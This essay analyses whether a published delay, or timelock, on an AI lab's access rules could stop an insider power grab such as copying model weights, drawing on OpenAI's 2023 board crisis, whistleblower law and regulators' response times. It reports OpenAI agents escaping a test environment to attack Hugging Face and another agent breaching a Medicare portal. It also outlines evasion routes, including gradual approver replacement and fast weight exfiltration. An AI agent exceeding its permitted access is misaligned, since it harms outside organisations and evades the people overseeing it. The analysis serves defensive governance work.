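No AI developer has publicly described a timelock on its access policy, and no published study seems to have tested whether one would stop a power grab. The case for a timelock therefore rests on analogy with blockchains and with how quickly staff, boards and governments have reacted to events at AI companies. Most of the evidence on these reactions comes from OpenAI, whose crises are unusually well documented.

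The closest thing to a direct proposal is in *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), which argues that people seizing power have always needed many others to cooperate, such as soldiers and officials, and that AI systems loyal to one leader could replace them. It recommends that developers check models for secret loyalties, train them to refuse to help with coups, and share access to the most powerful capabilities among several groups. These measures aren't timelocks, but a timelock could protect them, for example by preventing a chief executive from repealing a shared-access rule overnight.

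### OpenAI in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days, he had an agreement to return. The timeline below uses Pacific time and draws mainly on CNN (2023) and *Timeline of the 106-Hour OpenAI Saga, Altman Will Return, New Board Formed* (2023) from Synthedia, a newsletter that collected other outlets' reports.

| Time | Time since the dismissal | Event |
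|---|---|---|
| Thursday evening | | Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, learns of the plan; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a board member, invites Altman to a call |
| Friday, about 12:00 | 0 | The board dismisses Altman by video call |
| Friday, 12:23 | 23 minutes | Sutskever sends a call link to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who learns that he has lost his board seat |
| Friday, about 12:30 | 30 minutes | OpenAI announces the dismissal and names Murati interim chief executive |
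| Friday evening | Several hours | Staff ask Sutskever whether this was a coup; Brockman and three senior researchers resign |
| Saturday | About 1 day | Investors press for Altman's return, and the board starts negotiating with him |
| Sunday afternoon | About 2 days | Altman negotiates at OpenAI's office, wearing a guest badge |
| Sunday night | About 2½ days | Talks fail; the board appoints Emmett Shear as interim chief executive, and Microsoft says it will hire Altman and Brockman |
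| Monday morning | Under 3 days | Hundreds of employees sign a letter telling the board to resign |
| Monday evening | Just over 3 days | More than 700 of about 770 employees have signed |
| Tuesday night | 106 hours | OpenAI announces an agreement in principle for Altman's return under a new board |

Oreskovic (2023), in *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup*, relays a report that the board missed a 5 p.m. deadline on Saturday, while CNN puts a deadline at the same hour on Sunday. The accounts agree that staff responded quickly. Tech Brew (2023) reports that 95% of employees had signed by Monday evening.

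Three days would fit within the fictional lab's seven-day delay, but OpenAI's staff had several advantages that people resisting a power grab might lack. The board announced its decision within half an hour, so staff didn't have to uncover it themselves. They could organise openly because they were supporting the chief executive and Murati was pushing for the same result. According to Synthedia, Microsoft had offered all of them jobs, so they risked little by threatening to resign. Many also had money at stake, because the dismissal endangered a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

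The number of signatures probably overstates how far the signers agreed. Sutskever signed too, although he had helped remove Altman. At the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He said he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026). Helen Toner, another director who voted for the dismissal, has said that many employees feared retaliation if they didn't support Altman. An investigation commissioned by the new board concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

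The board had the formal power to dismiss the chief executive and used it, but pressure from staff and investors reversed the decision in 106 hours. The episode wasn't clearly a power grab by either side. It matters for a timelock because fast, united employees can strengthen the person at the top. If the director of the fictional lab were popular, her staff might write the same kind of letter against the veto holders who had blocked her.

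### What could hold staff back

AI staff organised in public again in July 2026, with an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". People who write an open letter can choose when to publish it and usually lose little by taking another week, whereas employees who want to stop the director's proposal have a fixed deadline. Some of those employees may also not know enough to object.

At the fictional lab, only a few people receive the full notice, and an engineer who sees the danger may be unable to warn outsiders without breaking a confidentiality agreement.

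Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has forbidden developers of frontier models to punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company who can investigate. The law protects only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which might exclude an engineer on the night team.

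The act also defines catastrophic risk by listing dangers such as cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and help with biological weapons. The list doesn't include a director wanting a private copy of a model, so the researcher who objected to the night-team proposal would have to argue that it created one of the listed dangers.

SB 53 requires large developers to have an anonymous reporting channel, but its deadlines are much longer than the lab's delays. The developer must update the person who made the report every month and pass reports to its officers and directors at least once a quarter. A developer that did only the minimum could tell its board about a change eleven weeks after a fourteen-day delay had ended.

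EU whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Organisations that receive a report generally have seven days to acknowledge it and three months to give feedback, so a seven-day objection period could end before the acknowledgement arrives. The rules also protect people who go public about an imminent danger to the public interest, which may be the only route fast enough. An employee who does this doesn't have to be right about the danger, but she needs reasonable grounds to believe it exists and may have only a few days to find them.

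Legal protection doesn't remove the fear of retaliation either, because a court may take years to compensate someone who loses her job. The public learned in May 2024 that departing OpenAI employees could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped the condition, which had given people a strong reason to stay quiet.

The threat to resign worked in 2023 because OpenAI needed its staff. AI labs may be coming to need their staff less. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic (September 2026) reported that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. People also still supervised the work, so the company couldn't simply dismiss a quarter of its researchers. But if AI could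 do 60% of a lab's work without supervision, a walkout by half the staff would stop only 20% of the work, compared with 50% at a lab where people did everything.

Staff can resist without a mass walkout. At the fictional lab, an engineer on duty has to start each approved change within three days, or the approval lapses. A few engineers could block the night-team proposal by refusing to start it. The director could order someone else to do it, but she would have to find that person before the deadline. If the lab had an AI agent start every approved change automatically, staff could no longer block changes this way, even if they all kept their jobs.

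### What outsiders can do, and how quickly

A board can act faster than any other body with authority over a company's executives. OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of directors remove a fellow director by written consent, without a formal meeting or warning. Dismissing Altman took one call, but Sutskever had already spent weeks winning over other directors. A board committee that first learns of the director's proposal from a notice would have to do all its persuading during the objection period.

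American federal courts can issue a temporary restraining order within a day or so, and in urgent cases they can do it before hearing the other side. An order issued without that hearing normally lasts up to fourteen days. The applicant has to show a legal right to sue and an immediate harm that money couldn't repair. An employee who dislikes an access rule might not have that right, and an outsider worried about the public probably wouldn't.

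Musk's case gives a rough idea of how long a dispute over control of an AI company can take. He sued OpenAI in federal court on 5 August 2024 and at the end of November asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would last until the case was decided. The judge refused it about three months later, in early March 2025. On 18 May 2026, more than 21 months after he sued, the jury rejected his claims because he had brought them too late.

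State attorneys general can investigate and ask a court for an order. The attorneys general of California and Delaware have particular authority over OpenAI because a non-profit controls it. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to restructure, and in October 2025 the two offices let a revised version go ahead. They had no reason to hurry over a planned reorganisation, but ten months of negotiation would be too slow to stop a change due next week.

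Most regulators' powers apply to what a company sells or to harm that has already happened. Since August 2026 the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate general-purpose models, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market, but withdrawing a model wouldn't delete the director's private copy. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within fifteen days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will set a shorter ordinary limit of 72 hours. But SB 53 counts the theft of weights as an incident only if it causes death or injury, and the director could argue that there was no theft because the new rule permitted her to read the weights.

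Cloud providers have more immediate power over labs that rent their computers, though not over labs with their own data centres. According to Synthedia, much of Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI was in computing credits that it hadn't yet delivered in November 2023. Oreskovic relays a report that investors wanted Microsoft to threaten to withhold computing power unless OpenAI's board took Altman back. A provider can cut off a customer in minutes, but this would also cut off everyone who uses the customer's products, and the provider usually has no reason to read the customer's access policy.

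Evaluators who work inside a lab could read a notice the day it came out. Anthropic committed in September 2026 to embedding outside evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. But an evaluator who can only inspect and report still has to persuade someone else to act, and the company may decide what the evaluator looks at.

| Who | Fastest likely response | Power over an access change | Main obstacle |
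|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Hours, once a majority agrees | Can order executives to drop it, or dismiss them | Directors may depend on the executives for information |
| Court | A day or so for an emergency order; months for a longer one | Can forbid the change | Someone with a right to sue needs evidence of immediate harm |
| State attorney general | Days to seek an emergency order; months for a full review | Can investigate and go to court | Has to learn of the change and find a law it breaks |
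| AI regulator | Days to ask questions; weeks or months to order anything | Mainly over products and reported incidents | An internal change may break no rule |
| Cloud provider | Minutes to cut off service | Can stop the lab from using rented computers | Hurts every customer, and can't reach a copy elsewhere |
| Embedded evaluator | The same day | Depends on the contract; a veto at the fictional lab | The lab pays the evaluator and may limit the work |

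(The times in the table are estimates, apart from those already given for particular cases.)

### Two OpenAI incidents as measured delays

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Both cases are useful because there are dates for when somebody noticed the unauthorised activity and when outsiders heard about it, though nobody at OpenAI was trying to seize power in either.

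| Event | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 11 July | 19 June, Australian time |
| OpenAI recognises what its agents did | 20 July (day 9) | By 12 August (day 54) |
| OpenAI tells the affected organisation | 20–21 July (days 9–10) | 10 September (day 83) |
| The public learns of OpenAI's role | 21 July (day 10) | 24 September (day 97) |

Hugging Face detected its intruders, ended the attack, and disclosed it on 16 July. It had already gone to the police without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether OpenAI was also affected. Willison's (2026) *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* recounts that OpenAI connected the attack to its own models only on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials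 and learned that they already had been. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* repeats a Wall Street Journal report that the agents appeared to have been active on the open internet for several days before anyone stopped them.

Outside analysis took longer. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, published a 91-page analysis on 26 August, 46 days after the attack. OpenAI (2026) had said in a 29 July update to its disclosure of the incident that it was working with them. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, so their analysis didn't cover the week when OpenAI was failing to connect the two incidents.

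OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach when the Hugging Face attack prompted it to review its records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. It then took 29 days to email the Australian agency responsible. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that "It took until September 10 before there was any notification at all", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). He also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

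A timelock would avoid much of this delay, because the lab has to publish a change before it can take effect. But Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* also reconstructs what happened after the warning arrived in the Australian case, using documents tabled in parliament. The warning email reached a public inbox at 2:42 a.m. on a Thursday, and nobody saw it until 2:12 p.m. on Friday. Staff began checking the claim on Monday, confirmed it on Tuesday, and took the portal offline at 6 p.m. that day.

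Action came five days and 15 hours after the warning. A regulator working at the same pace would have 33 hours left in the lab's seven-day objection period, and would miss a three-day one. A seven-day delay would have ended before the minister responsible held a formal meeting, on the eighth day after the email, and before the prime minister's office heard, on the ninth.

The agency rated the incident as low impact, so it might have moved faster in a crisis. But it only had to switch off its own portal, whereas a regulator would also have to make a company obey. Writing to a named official instead of a general inbox might have saved a day and a half.

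### How the delay fares against different power grabs

A timelock works best against power grabs like the night-team proposal, because the director can't do anything until she changes a rule, and she has to give warning of the change. In 2023, OpenAI's staff organised within three days. Here, one researcher's objection would add fourteen days to the delay and require four of the five veto holders to vote in favour. If the timelock failed, the most likely reasons would be that nobody understood the notice or that nobody wanted to be the first to object.

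An insider who already has the access she needs doesn't have to give any warning. An engineer who handles the weights during training could copy them immediately, and a chief executive with permission to direct thousands of AI agents could give them a private task. The lab would then depend on detecting the misuse, which took OpenAI nine days in one case and up to 54 in the other. A timelock helps only by keeping this group small. If forty people can each copy the weights without help when the lab introduces the timelock, all forty still can afterwards.

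Suppose instead that the chief executive wants the copy, and the board supports her. The notice may state her real reason, such as competition or national security. If the three veto holders other than the outside evaluators side with her, she needs only one of the two evaluators to reach four votes. If both evaluators refuse, she can propose replacing them, and the other three veto holders won't cancel that proposal.

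Replacing the evaluators takes fourteen days. She would probably wait until they had gone before proposing the copy, because until then the two of them could cancel it. The copy then takes another fourteen days. If an employee uses the power to extend the objection period each time, both waits double:

```
no extensions:    14 + 14              =  28 days
two extensions:   (14 + 14) + (14 + 14)  =  56 days
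```

A united management can therefore change the access rules in four to eight weeks, unless the outside organisations that hold a key to the weights refuse to use it. That is long enough to get an emergency court order, but Musk waited longer for a ruling on his preliminary injunction. The key holders would probably matter more than anyone on the staff.

A power grab that spreads over months can avoid alarming anyone. The director could replace one of the nine approvers each month with someone who reports to her. Each replacement would come with an accurate notice and a seven-day wait, but none would give people a good reason to object. After nine months, she would control all the approvals.

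To make the overall change visible, the lab could compare its current rules with those of a year earlier:

```
gained this year  =  entries in permitted(today)
                     but not in permitted(a year ago)
```

The comparison should also include how many approvers report to each executive. If one executive's number had risen from one to seven, the eighth replacement would look very different from the first. A slow plan also gives boards and regulators more time to act, if somebody shows them the comparison.

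The last kind of power grab is complete once the weights have been copied out of the lab. If the file were two terabytes, an invented size, a ten-gigabit-per-second connection could copy it in about 27 minutes. Every response, even one that takes only hours, would come too late to prevent the copy. Outsiders might still stop the director from using it, since running a large model takes many specialised chips, and a court or a cloud provider could deny her the ones it could find. But she could also store the copy until people stopped looking.

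### When breaking the delay openly is useful evidence

A director who can't wait out the delay may bypass it, for example by ordering an administrator to change the rule directly on the access servers, or by announcing that the emergency path now covers outside copies. Even if the delay doesn't stop her, it may make her easier to resist, because she has broken a rule that everyone can read.

When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, employees had no specific act to check. The board told the public that he had been "not consistently candid in his communications". Axios' *OpenAI chaos* (2023) records that the next day, a memo from the chief operating officer told staff the dismissal wasn't a response to malfeasance or to the company's safety or security practices. Nearly all employees backed the chief executive they knew. With a timelock, if a change that should wait fourteen days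 takes effect on the third, staff can recognize the breach without judging anyone's character or understanding what the change is for. Each of them also knows that colleagues can see the same breach, which makes it less frightening to object first. They can also show a board or a judge when the breach happened, rather than report only a suspicion.

Evidence of a breach can help protect the weights only if people see it before the copying finishes. If copying the weights takes 27 minutes, evidence that arrives an hour later can support a prosecution but is too late to protect them. If the administrator who changes the access rule can also erase the record of the change, people may never see the evidence, so the lab needs to keep its records where that administrator can't alter them.

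An order to skip the delay is also weaker evidence of wrongdoing when there is a believable excuse for it. During a real intrusion, such an order may look like decisive leadership, and some honest executives would give one. If the lab has already skipped the delay ten times that year because a project was late, the eleventh time won't alarm anybody. The lab can keep bypasses useful as a warning sign by treating every one as an incident that the board and the outside evaluators must review, even when the reason was harmless.

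Finally, someone has to be willing and able to act on the evidence. A chief executive with the support of her board and most of her staff may openly break the rule and lose nothing. If AI systems can also do the work of anyone who resigns in protest, pressure has to come from people outside the lab.

| Kind of power grab | What the delay provides | Who could act in time | Value of forcing an open breach |
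|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a rule change | 7 to 14 days' warning, or up to 28 with an objection | Staff and veto holders, if they read and understand the notice | High, if the records are safe and the weights are still inside |
| Uses access already held | No warning | Only people or software watching for misuse | None, because the insider doesn't need to break the delay |
| Has top management's backing | About 4 to 8 weeks | Outside key holders; possibly a court | Moderate outside the lab; low inside if staff support the chief executive |
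| Spreads over months | A separate warning for each small step | Staff, the board and regulators, if someone compares the rules over time | Low, because a patient insider can obey every delay |
| Is finished once the weights are copied | Time before the copy, if the insider needs a rule change; none afterwards | Veto holders and key holders before the copy; afterwards, others can only try to limit its use | Low, unless the alarm stops the copy before it finishes |
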